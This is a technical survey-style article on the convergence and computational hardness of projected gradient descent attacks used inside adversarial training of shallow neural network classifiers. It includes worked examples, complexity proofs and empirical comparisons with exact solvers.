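# Convergence of projected gradient attacks inside adversarial training of shallow networks

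## Adversarial training and the attack inside it

Adversarial training trains a classifier so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the label it receives. A neural network that sorts photographs almost perfectly will often mislabel one after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice. Each step of adversarial training therefore searches for a small change to the input, called a perturbation, that raises the current network's loss (a measure of its error on an example). The optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe this as the de facto approach to training robust models. The search is usually a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Whether those few steps find a good perturbation is only partly known, even for networks with a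 single hidden layer.

### The min-max problem

The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write x for an input, y for its label, θ for the weights and L for the loss. The radius ν is the largest distance allowed between x and its perturbed version x′. Training looks for weights that solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ν of L(θ, x′, y) ]

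where E is the average over the data. The maximum sits inside the minimum, so a program that attacks this problem has two loops. The inner loop searches for x′ with the weights fixed, and the outer loop updates the weights.

A small value of the whole expression guarantees that the loss is small at every allowed point, because the inner "max" takes the loss at the worst one. If the inner loop of a training run returns a weaker x′, training has only made the loss small at that x′, and the loss may still be large at other allowed points.

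### The network and its errors

The proofs concern shallow networks, meaning networks with one hidden layer. In the version that Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, analyse, the output is

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x)

The network has m hidden units. Unit r takes the dot product of the input with its weight vector w_r, a row of the matrix W, and applies the activation σ to the result. Each output weight a_r is set at random to +κ or −κ, and training changes only W. The hidden units have no bias terms (constants added before the activation). The activation is the leaky ReLU, which returns z for positive z and αz for negative z, where α is between 0 and 1. The network is linear when α = 1, and the activation is the ordinary ReLU when α = 0.

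Labels are +1 or −1, so the signed score z = y f(x) is positive when the network classifies x correctly and negative when it does not. The standard training loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−z), which falls as the signed score rises. The clean error is the probability that z is negative at x, and the robust error is the probability that z is negative at some x′ within distance ν of x. Multiplying W by a positive constant multiplies every score by the same constant, so it changes neither error.

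### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss step by step while keeping the perturbed input within a set distance of the original. It is called descent because the method comes from minimisation, although here it is used to maximise. Mianjy and Arora analyse the following version, which uses Euclidean distance.

1. Start at x₁ = x.
2. At the current point x_t, compute the gradient g_t of the attack's objective with respect to the input.
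3. Step to u = x_t + ηg_t, where η is the step size.
4. If u is within distance ν of x, take it as x_{t+1}. Otherwise pull it back towards x until it is: x_{t+1} = x + ν(u − x)/‖u − x‖.
5. When the step budget runs out, return the visited point with the highest objective.

Almost every line of the attack involves a choice. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point near x, measure distance by the largest change to any one coordinate (the max norm), and step along the sign of each gradient entry instead of the raw gradient. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, they take 40 steps of 0.01 inside a radius of 0.3. Feng and Paudice's version returns the last point rather than the best one. Mianjy and Arora change the objective, maximizing a "reflected" loss, −log(1 + e^z), instead of the logistic loss.

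Under the logistic loss, an attack that uses raw gradient steps barely moves a confidently correct input. The gradient of log(1 + e^−z) with respect to the input is, up to sign, the gradient of the score multiplied by 1/(1 + e^z), a factor of about 0.007 at z = 5. Sign steps do not shrink in this way, but they also fail once the factor is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this failure on a published defence.

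The strength of a PGD attack depends heavily on its step size. On classifiers for cybersecurity data, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD with 10 small steps was weaker than a single large step, and became stronger only at step sizes of 0.05 and above. For image classifiers, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) found that a step size of a quarter of the perturbation radius worked best or nearly best for Euclidean attacks, and a tenth of the radius for max-norm attacks. These fractions are rules of thumb, and Croce and Hein point out that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems.

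### The linear case needs no search

Suppose the classifier is linear, f(x) = w·x. Moving from x to x′ changes the signed score by y w·(x′ − x), and the most negative value this can take at Euclidean distance ν is −ν‖w‖, with the move pointing straight against yw. So the worst perturbation is

x′ = x − νy w/‖w‖

and the worst signed score is y w·x − ν‖w‖.

If w = (3, 4), x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1, the score w·x is 3 + 2 = 5, and ‖w‖ = 5. At radius 0.5, the worst point is (1, 0.5) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, 0.1), where the score is 2.1 + 0.4 = 2.5, so the predicted label is still +1. At radius 1.2, the worst point is (0.28, −0.46), where the score is −1 and the predicted label flips. The Euclidean distance from x to the line where the score is zero is 1, so the label flips once the radius exceeds 1.

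*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the same argument for any convex, decreasing loss, and for other norms through Hölder's inequality. In the max norm, the worst perturbation shifts each coordinate by ν in a direction set by the sign of its weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noted this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and their one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is therefore exact for logistic regression. Adversarial training of a linear model reduces to ordinary minimisation of log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ν‖w‖)). PGD is unnecessary here, though it would find the same worst-case point because the gradient always points the same way.

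### Two hidden units are enough to break this

Now take two hidden units with w₁ = (1, −1) and w₂ = (−1, −1), both output weights equal to −1, and α = 0.1. For an input (p, q),

f(p, q) = −σ(p − q) − σ(−p − q)

Let x = (0, 1) with label +1. Both units receive −1 and return −0.1, so the signed score is 0.2 and the network classifies x correctly. The radius is 0.9.

As long as both units receive negative inputs, the score is 0.2q, so lowering it means reducing q. PGD started at x therefore moves straight down and stops at the edge of the allowed disc, at (0, 0.1), where the score is 0.02 and the label is unchanged. Every further step points directly out of the disc and is projected back to the same point, and all nearby allowed points have a higher score. Changing the step size or the number of steps does not help.

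But the attack can flip the label. To the right, where p exceeds q, the first unit switches on and the score becomes −0.9p + 1.1q. Its lowest value in the disc is −0.179, at about (0.570, 0.303), and by symmetry the score is equally low at (−0.570, 0.303). Halfway between these points, at (0, 0.303), the score is +0.061. The logistic loss is therefore about 0.79 at the two points and 0.66 at their midpoint. A concave function can't be lower at a midpoint than at both ends, so the attack's objective is not concave, and gradient ascent is no longer guaranteed to find its maximum.

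A random start usually lets the attack succeed here. With small steps, roughly 85% of starting points drawn uniformly from the disc lead to a flip. The rest lie within about 0.11 of the vertical line through x, and from them the attack ends at (0, 0.1).

### Two properties of the score

The leaky ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so σ(z) = σ′(z)z, where σ′ is the slope (1 or α). The gradient of the output in the input is

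∇f(x) = a₁σ′(w₁·x)w₁ + … + a_mσ′(w_m·x)w_m

The dot product of the input gradient with x turns each term back into a_rσ(w_r·x), so ∇f(x)·x = f(x). At (0.570, 0.303) in the example, the gradient is (−0.9, 1.1) and the product is −0.513 + 0.334 = −0.179, which matches the output. A bias term would break the identity because it adds a term to the output that the product lacks.

The same formula limits how fast the output can change. Each |a_r| is κ and each slope is at most 1, so the gradient is no longer than κ(‖w₁‖ + … + ‖w_m‖). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that sum is at most √m‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of W. The output is continuous and made of linear pieces, so for any two inputs

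|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ κ√m‖W‖ ‖x − x′‖

An input whose signed score exceeds νκ√m‖W‖ is therefore safe at radius ν. Checking this takes little compute and requires no attack, but the guarantee can be very loose. In the two-unit example, κ√m‖W‖ is 2.83, which certifies x only up to a radius of 0.071, even though the nearest point where the score reaches zero is 0.774 away.

### What it means for the attack to converge

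"The attack converged" can mean at least four things, and a proof of one may say little about the others.

The weakest sense of convergence is that PGD has reached a stationary point, where another step leaves x′ in place, but even this can fail. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD with sign steps of fixed size often cycles between a few points on the boundary of the allowed set. Since the update depends only on the current point, an attack that revisits a point will repeat the loop forever.

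A stationary point need not be a local maximum, which is a point where no nearby allowed point has a higher loss. If the radius in the two-unit example is increased from 0.9 to exactly 1, PGD started at x stops at the origin (taking the slope of σ at zero to be α). The score there is zero, but allowed points arbitrarily close to the left and right have negative scores, so the origin is not a local maximum.

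A near-global maximum is a point whose objective is within a stated gap of the maximum over the whole allowed set. The point (0, 0.1) at radius 0.9 is a local maximum but not the global one. For deep networks, there is some evidence that the difference between local and global maxima rarely matters. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found many distinct local maxima with very similar losses. However, restarts find only the maxima that PGD reaches, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

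Last, the attack may have flipped the label, which is what the robust error counts. This is not equivalent to any of the other three. A flip can come long before any maximum. On an undefended image classifier, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps. The exact global maximum may not flip the label at all, as in the linear example at radius 0.5, where it proves that the input is safe. A near-global maximum can also miss a flip that the exact one achieves. If the best perturbation makes the score only slightly negative, a point slightly short of it can still have a positive score, and Mianjy and Arora note that the time PGD needs to get close enough can then grow without bound.

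### What a weak attack costs

An attack that flips a label proves that the input is vulnerable, but it can also miss vulnerable inputs. The robust accuracy it measures (the share of inputs that are correct and stay correct under the attack) is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure. For the same MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. When Croce and Hein ran a stronger set of attacks on more than 50 published classifiers, the measured robust accuracy of 13 of them fell by over 10 points.

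A poorly converged attack harms training through the weight update. The usual justification for updating on x′ alone is Danskin's theorem. Under certain conditions, the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at the maximising x′. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner loop is only approximate, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a substantially suboptimal x′ can make the update misleading. In practice, people still stop the inner loop early.

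An exact maximiser is not always enough either. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a result by Latorre and colleagues that training on one of several maximisers can raise the robust loss. This happens in the two-unit network. Moving its hidden weights by 0.1 times the gradient of the score at the right-hand worst point improves the score there from −0.179 to −0.137. But the score at the left-hand worst point drops from −0.179 to −0.184, so the update makes the worst case over the disc worse.

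Even so, Mądry and colleagues trained networks that withstood their strongest attacks far better than ordinary ones. They acknowledged that their networks broke the theorem's conditions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily. A one-step inner loop did fail at large radii, where networks trained against FGSM overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD. At small radii, where the loss is often close to linear around each input, FGSM found perturbations close to those of PGD and was a reasonable attack to train against.

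## Finding the exact worst perturbation: hardness proofs and measurements on small networks

In the two-unit example, PGD usually found the flip when it started from a random point. With hundreds of inputs and units, the starting points that lead to a flip can be far rarer, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no efficient algorithm finds the worst perturbation on every shallow ReLU network. Exact solvers can still sometimes complete the search on trained networks, and where they have, PGD missed a modest share of the flips at small radii and a large share at large radii.

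### The cost of an exact search

One exact method searches every region of the input space where the network is linear. Each hidden unit switches on or off across a hyperplane, the set of inputs where w_r·x is zero, and the m hyperplanes divide the space into these regions. Finding the best allowed point in a single region is easy, and comparing those points across all regions gives the exact worst perturbation. The method is slow because the number of regions grows roughly as m^d for d inputs. A hundred units without biases divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 200 regions, but they can divide a ten-dimensional one into about 3.8 trillion, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs.

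Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* whether a cleverer method could avoid this growth. Their basic problem, positivity, is to decide from a network's weights whether any input makes the output positive. For one hidden layer, they prove that no algorithm solves it in time ρ(d)·N^o(d), where N is the number of bits needed to write the network down, ρ is any function, and o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d. A running time such as 2^d·N³ is therefore impossible, and going through the regions is close to the best anyone can do.

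The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a basic problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Earlier work had shown that positivity is NP-hard, but not whether the problem becomes tractable when there are few inputs.

### How a graph becomes a network

The proof turns a puzzle about graphs into a network. Take a graph whose nodes have k colours, and ask whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another (a multicoloured clique). The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input stands for the choice of a node. Every node gets a whole number ω, and three ReLU units produce a narrow spike of height 1 at that number:

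max(0, 8(x − ω) + 1) − max(0, 16(x − ω)) + max(0, 8(x − ω) − 1)

This is 1 at x = ω and 0 once x is more than 1/8 away. Every edge gets a similar spike in the sum of two inputs, placed at the sum of its two nodes' numbers. The nodes' numbers must have pairwise sums that all differ, as 1, 2, 4, 8 do. With 1, 2, 3, 4, the pairs 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would share a spike, making two different edges indistinguishable.

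If the graph has a k-clique, an input at the peak of the clique's k node spikes and k(k − 1)/2 edge spikes reaches the maximum total, k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise, the maximum is at least 1 lower. With three colours (k = 3), the maximum is 6 if a clique exists and at most 5 if not, so subtracting 5 at the output makes the network positive somewhere exactly when there is a clique. The function is flat between the spikes, so gradient ascent has no direction to follow there.

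This network uses biases, which the networks in the present proofs lack. Froese and colleagues remove them by adding an input, q, and multiplying each hidden bias by q and the output constant by |q|. Two extra ReLU units can compute |q|. The new network agrees with the old one at q = 1, and they check that the new network has a positive point only if the old one does.

The same question also has a geometric form. Multiplying each hidden weight vector by the size of its output weight lets every output weight be +1 or −1 without changing the network's output. Each unit then corresponds to the line segment from the origin to w_r. Adding up the segments of the positive units gives a zonotope, which in the plane is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel, and the negative units give another. The network is positive somewhere exactly when the negative zonotope does not contain the positive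 one. For example, positive units (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the unit square, and a negative unit (1, 1) gives its diagonal. The diagonal does not contain the square, and the output at (1, −1) is 1.

### From the whole space to the allowed ball

Positivity concerns the whole input space, while an attack searches a small set around one input. Froese and colleagues prove that, for a box-shaped set, even approximating the maximum output within any multiplicative factor is just as hard as deciding positivity, because any such approximation would show whether the maximum is positive.

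A rescaling argument extends the result to a Euclidean ball. It uses the clique network without biases and centres the ball at the input where q = 1 and everything else is 0. No spike is active there, so with three colours the output is −5 and the label −1 is correct. If a clique exists, some point with q = 1 flips the label, but it may lie far away. Multiplying the weights on the other inputs by S brings that point S times closer to the centre, so a large enough S puts it inside the ball. If there is no clique, no point at any distance flips the label.

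So deciding whether an attack can succeed is hard for ReLU networks of exactly the form that Mianjy and Arora use, with no biases and output weights of ±κ, when perturbations are limited to a Euclidean ball. The same argument works for the max norm. It also works at every radius, however small, because larger weights can compensate.

Fixing the signs of the output weights makes the search easier in only one of two cases. If the label times the output weight is positive for every unit, the signed score is convex in the input, and gradient methods can minimise it. If the product is negative for every unit, as in the two-unit example, the score is concave and the minimum is again hard to find. When the ball is centred at the origin, the task in this second case is to find the longest vector in a zonotope. Froese and colleagues report recent proofs, by other groups, that solving this exactly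 requires a running time with an exponent proportional to d. They also give a randomised approximation algorithm in which d affects only a separate factor of the running time, so approximation is easier than exact search for these networks.

### Leaky ReLU does not escape

A small slope on the negative side might seem to help, because the spikes depend on units that return exactly zero. But two leaky units can reproduce one ReLU unit whenever α is below 1:

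max(0, z) = [σ(z) + ασ(−z)] / (1 − α²)

The bracket is z − α²z for positive z and αz − αz = 0 for negative z. We can move the factors α and 1/(1 − α²) into the hidden weights, so the two units can share the original unit's output weight. A leaky network with 2m units can therefore compute any ReLU network with m units exactly, so every hardness result above also applies to leaky networks.

The slope affects the size of the weights. They grow by a factor of about 1.01 at α = 0.1 and by a factor of about 50 at α = 0.99. At α = 1 the formula breaks down, as expected, because the network is linear. Near α = 1, a hard instance needs large weights to produce a small change in the score, so approximation guarantees that improve as α approaches 1 remain possible.

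### Attacking deeper networks, and training robust ones

Marro and Lombardi (2023) had earlier proved, in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, in the max norm and in other p-norms. Their proof builds on a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues about verifying linear properties of networks. It constructs a classifier that computes a logical formula, so that finding an adversarial example requires satisfying the formula. These classifiers can have any depth, so the theorem alone does not show that the problem is hard for shallow networks.

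They also study the simplest form of robust training, which is deciding whether some valid setting of the parameters makes the network robust at one given input. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe contains problems that stay hard even for a machine that could solve every NP problem instantly. In adversarial training, then, solving the inner loop exactly would not make the outer loop easy.

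Marro and Lombardi suggest that this explains why attackers keep breaking new defences. The theorem only weakly supports that explanation, since it covers worst-case networks and a single input. Much of the difficulty also comes from requiring the weights to be "valid", because if they could all be set to zero, the classifier would be constant and therefore robust everywhere.

### An approximate attack by polynomial optimisation

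Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, relax the radius instead of the objective. Their attack either finds an adversarial example within distance γν of the input or certifies that none exists within distance ν. The factor γ ≥ 1 is how much they enlarge the radius to make the attack efficient, and it equals 1 for linear classifiers. For classifiers given by the sign of a degree-2 polynomial, they prove a polynomial-time guarantee in the max norm with γ of order √log d.

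The method replaces each coordinate of the perturbation with a vector and each product of coordinates with an inner product. This gives a semidefinite program, an efficiently solvable convex problem whose optimum is at least as high as the true maximum. If this optimum leaves the label unchanged, the input is safe. Otherwise, a random Gaussian projection turns the vectors back into numbers. On average the result reaches the optimum of the relaxed problem, but each coordinate varies randomly on a scale of up to ν, and the largest of the d coordinates typically exceeds ν by a factor of about √log d. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, √log d is about 2.6, and the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant, so the guarantee can be loose at the radii people use on MNIST.

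Training is similarly hard. Awasthi and colleagues show that, under the standard assumption that NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably learn a degree-2 classifier with robust error below 1/4 at the full radius, even when a perfect one exists.

They adapt the attack to ReLU networks with one hidden layer by writing each unit as (|z| + z)/2. Here the guarantee holds only under regularity conditions on the solution of the semidefinite program. They call this unsatisfactory because the conditions concern the solution rather than the network, and they leave finding a condition on the network's structure as an open problem. The clique networks show that some condition is unavoidable. When the graph has no clique, no perturbation of any size flips the network's label, so allowing the attack a larger radius does not help. An efficient attack with this guarantee for all shallow ReLU networks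 would therefore decide whether the clique exists, whatever the value of γ.

### Which guarantees for PGD remain possible

If PGD could find a flip on every shallow network that has one, in a number of steps polynomial in the network's size, it would solve the clique puzzle in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Random restarts hardly make such a guarantee more plausible, since an efficient randomised solution to the puzzle would be almost as surprising as P = NP.

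A theorem can avoid this conflict by restricting the weights, for instance by making them random, since random weights are very unlikely to encode a difficult graph. It can also restrict the radius ν, but the bound has to depend on the weights, so that the gradient changes little across the ball. A bound on ν alone is not enough, because the clique network works at every radius.

The remaining option is approximation, as in Mianjy and Arora's result for leaky ReLU. An approximate method may be guaranteed to find a flip only when some perturbation pushes the signed score well below zero, relative to the size of the weights. The hardness proofs allow this, but they limit how fast the method can be. In the clique networks, the score at a flip is smaller in magnitude than the norm of the weights by only a polynomial factor. A method whose running time grew only polynomially as the required distance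 below zero shrank would again solve the clique problem in polynomial time.

### What exact solvers find on trained networks

Hard instances do not show how often PGD fails in practice. Measuring that requires computing the true robust error and comparing it with the error under PGD. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) did this in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* for classifiers of MNIST digits and of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

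Their solver describes the network by linear constraints, plus a variable b for each ReLU that can only be 0 or 1. If the unit's input s lies between known bounds l and u, its output t has to satisfy

t ≥ s, t ≥ 0, t ≤ ub, t ≤ s − l(1 − b)

With b = 1 these force t = s, and with b = 0 they force t = 0. The solver searches over the settings of b and over the perturbed input together. If it finishes, it has either found an adversarial example or proved that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues stopped it after 1,200 seconds per image. Some of their MNIST results, for perturbations in the max norm, were:

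| Network | Radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | True robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 500 units | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36% to 30.81% |
| Two hidden layers, 200 units each | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| Small convolutional network | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Same design, trained for 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| Same design, trained for 0.3 | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
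| Same design, trained for 0.4 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

The gap for the small convolutional network at radius 0.1 is only 0.27 percentage points. But all these error rates include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, and no attack can miss those. Among the correctly classified images that a perturbation could flip, PGD missed about 11% at radius 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. PGD with more steps or restarts would probably have missed fewer.

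The one-hidden-layer network is the closest to those studied in the proofs, and the only one in the table whose true error the solver could not determine. Even if every undecided image is safe, PGD missed 28% of the flippable images, more than twice the share for either of the other two networks at that radius.

Awasthi and colleagues also found that PGD missed many flips on a shallow network with 1,024 hidden units, which they had adversarially trained using PGD at radius 0.3. Their semidefinite attack flipped 244 of 800 random test images that PGD had failed to flip, and 297 of 300 that PGD had flipped. At radius 0.01, they took the 100 images with the closest top two outputs among those PGD had failed to flip, and flipped 45. These counts underestimate what the method can do, since the attack tried only one wrong class per image. Each semidefinite program takes about 200 seconds, which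 is far too slow for an inner loop.

### Near misses

Attacks do better when judged by distance than by missed flips. Marro and Lombardi used Tjeng's solver to compute the exact distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, for about 2,250 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared it with the shortest distance found by a pool of six attacks, including PGD, plus random noise. The networks were small, with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and some had been adversarially trained. On average, the pool overestimated the distance by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. These figures use the best result from seven methods, so PGD alone would do worse.

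An error of that size matters only when the nearest adversarial example is close to the radius. If an attack overestimates every distance by 4.1%, then at radius 0.1 it misses only images whose nearest adversarial example lies at a distance between 0.096 and 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues observed the same pattern with PGD, which was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was close to the radius.

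Marro and Lombardi knew of only one similar earlier comparison. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues tested the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method, on 90 MNIST images and a network of about 20,000 parameters.

### Why hardness and small gaps are compatible

The hardness theorems cover all possible weights, including weights built from a graph, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce those. For a given input, the difficulty depends largely on how many units can switch on or off inside the allowed set. If none can, the network is linear there, and following the gradient leads to the exact worst point.

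Tjeng and colleagues tested a small convolutional network trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. At radius 0.1, on average only 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs might switch, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. When the same design was trained with PGD instead, 546 might switch and the time rose to 136 seconds. In the one-hidden-layer network, 298 of 500 units might switch and the solver took 312 seconds.

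The evidence is probably also biased toward cases where few units can switch, because a solver finishes most easily on those. They are easier for PGD too. Marro and Lombardi's distances have a similar bias, because the two left out images for which the solver could not prove its answer optimal, on average 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images. PGD may well do worse on the cases that nobody has solved exactly.

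## Proofs for networks with random weights

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) uses the randomness of a network's weights before training to prove that PGD finds a local maximum of the loss when the radius is very small. Other work proves that a single gradient step usually flips the label, but at much larger distances from the input. Both proofs rely on a wide random network being almost linear near a typical input.

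### The convergence theorem

Deng and colleagues study a shallow network without biases whose activation is softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of ReLU. The hidden weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, so each weight vector w_r has length close to 1, and each output weight is +1/√m or −1/√m at random. The attack maximises the squared loss (y − f(x′))² over a Euclidean ball of radius ν, starting from a uniformly random point in the ball.

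The theorem requires that, up to constants,

- the width m is at least d^(5/2),
- the radius ν is below 1/(log m)²,
- the step size η is below both 1/(log m)² and ν².

With high probability over the weights, PGD then takes at most order 1/η² steps to reach a point on the sphere (the boundary of the ball) within order √η of a local maximum. If the step size then shrinks at a suitable rate, for instance in proportion to 1/t, PGD converges to the maximum itself. The third condition is slightly too weak as stated, because the proof needs √η to be small compared with ν. When η is just below ν², √η is about as large as the ball, so every point in the ball is within order √η of a maximum.

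These conditions are far from those used in practice. If we ignore the constants, a network with MNIST's 784 inputs would need about 17 million hidden units and a radius of about 0.004, and the bound on the number of steps would be roughly 6 billion. That bound is very pessimistic, since a path with that step size should cross such a small ball in a few hundred steps. The width and the radius are more serious restrictions.

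### How the proof works

The proof follows the path from the inside of the ball to the sphere, and then along the sphere.

Inside the ball, the gradient of the output never vanishes. It is a sum of m vectors of length about 1, each multiplied by a random sign, a slope between 0 and 1, and a factor of 1/√m. For small inputs the slopes are close to 1/2, so the sum has length about 0.5. Deng and colleagues use a central limit theorem to rule out a much shorter gradient, and show that the gradient changes little across the ball. Every step that stays inside therefore raises the loss by at least order η, and because the loss is bounded, the path must reach the sphere.

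On the sphere, only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface moves the point, because projection cancels the rest. As long as that part is longer than √η, each step raises the loss by at least order η², which gives the bound of 1/η² steps.

When ν is well below 1/log m, the sphere has no saddle points where the path could stall. At a saddle point, the loss would rise in some directions along the sphere and fall in others. Progress stops when the gradient points straight out of the ball or straight into it. If it points straight out, a move of length s along the sphere ends about s²/(2ν) below the tangent plane, which lowers the loss by that amount times the gradient's length. The network's curvature can raise the loss again, but by no more than order s² log m. For such small ν, the decrease is larger than this increase in every direction, so the point is a true maximum. If the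 gradient points straight in, the same comparison shows that the point is a true minimum.

The proof must still rule out convergence to the minima. The gradient's direction varies by less than 45 degrees over the ball, so the whole path moves in roughly one direction and meets the sphere on the side where the maxima are, opposite the minima. Once the path is near a maximum, the standard argument for concave functions shows that it stays there.

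### The residual assumption

The gradient of the squared loss is the gradient of the output multiplied by −2(y − f(x′)). If the residual y − f(x′) is zero, the attack has no gradient to follow, however large the gradient of the output is. Deng and colleagues assume that the size of the residual stays between two positive constants throughout the ball.

This is reasonable before training. For a small input, each softplus unit returns about log 2 = 0.69, and the random signs make the output roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.69. If the label is +1, the residual is within 0.1 of zero for only about 4% of random networks. But training is meant to shrink the residual, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this should slow the attack as training proceeds and that the weights become less Gaussian.

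The proof extends to any loss whose second derivative is bounded and whose derivative with respect to the output has absolute value between two positive constants. The logistic loss meets these conditions early in training, but its derivative shrinks towards zero once the network is confident. The reflected loss that Mianjy and Arora maximise avoids this shrinkage, because its derivative has absolute value at least 1/2 on every correctly classified input, but it does not keep the weights Gaussian.

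### One maximum at small radii

Deng and colleagues also prove that, below some threshold radius, the loss has only one local maximum on the sphere. At any maximum, the gradient of the loss points directly away from the centre of the ball. As the radius ν shrinks, the gradients across the ball become nearly parallel, so all the maxima must lie in one small patch of the sphere. Every critical point in that patch is a strict maximum, but two strict maxima would need some other kind of critical point between them, so there can be only one. PGD therefore reaches the global maximum with high probability. Deng and colleagues give no formula for the threshold.

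Their bounds imply, though, that over a ball of radius 1/(log m)², curvature accounts for only a fraction of order 1/log m of the change in the output. One step of length ν along the first gradient therefore changes the output almost as much as the best perturbation does, much as in the linear case, so further PGD steps add little.

### Input scale and late training

Deng and colleagues argue that smaller inputs make adversarial training easier. People usually set the perturbation radius to a fixed fraction of the input size, so scaling the inputs down also shrinks the radius.

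They first tested this on random networks with two inputs and 16 hidden units. They sampled 10,000 perturbations, started PGD from the worst one, and kept the best of ten step sizes. With inputs of size 0.01, the ball had a single maximum and PGD escaped within a few steps, even when the radius was 0.1, ten times the input size. This is roughly the radius the theorem allows at this width if its constants are close to 1. Larger inputs produced many local maxima and slow escapes unless the ratio of radius to input size was small. Wider networks generally had simpler landscapes.

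The second test used a deeper convolutional network that separates odd from even MNIST digits. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps in the wrong direction to find a bad starting point, then for 1,000 steps in the right direction. With inputs scaled to 0.1, the attack escaped easily even at a ratio of 10. At the largest scale, it had trouble escaping even at a ratio of 0.001. They used the same step size throughout, and the ball grows with the inputs, so some of the slowdown may only reflect the longer distance PGD had to cover.

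When the network was then adversarially trained on 200 images at the 0.1 scale, escape was still easy after a few passes through the data but much harder after many, and the effect was stronger for larger inputs. Either shrinking residuals or changed weights would explain this, and the experiment can't separate the two. The experiment also deliberately starts PGD at the worst point, where a random start would rarely land.

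The advice about input scale depends on the activation. Softplus is nearly linear close to zero, so small inputs make the whole network nearly linear. Shrinking the inputs does not help with a leaky ReLU network without biases, because multiplying the input and the radius by some factor multiplies every output by the same factor and leaves the shape of the landscape unchanged.

### Why one step flips the label

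*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) uses the same random weights but studies only whether an attack can change the sign of the output. It scales the input to length √d and proves that one gradient step of constant length, which is of order ‖x‖/√d, changes the sign with high probability.

With ReLU activations, max(0, w_r·x)² averages 1/2 because each w_r·x is a standard Gaussian. The output adds m such terms with random signs and divides by √m, so it is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation √(1/2), or 0.71. The gradient adds the weight vectors of the active units, about half of them, with the same signs and the same factor, so its length is also about 0.71. If the network were exactly linear, the distance to a sign flip would be |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is about the size of a standard Gaussian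 and thus below 2 in 95% of cases. An MNIST-sized input has length 28, so a change of 7% would usually be enough. A step of length 2 in a random direction typically changes the output by only about 0.05, so it would rarely flip the sign.

The network is not exactly linear, so the proof has to bound how much the gradient changes during the step. Bubeck and colleagues pick a step that would change the output by at least ten times |f(x)| if the network were linear. They show that the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length during this step. The real change in output is therefore at least 90% of the linear one, which is more than enough for the output to cross zero.

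For smooth activations, the gradient changes slowly because the units' curvatures have random signs and mostly cancel. Even in the worst direction, a move of length 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the proofs use the number of units that switch on or off instead. With 784 inputs, a sideways move of length 1 switches only about 1% of them.

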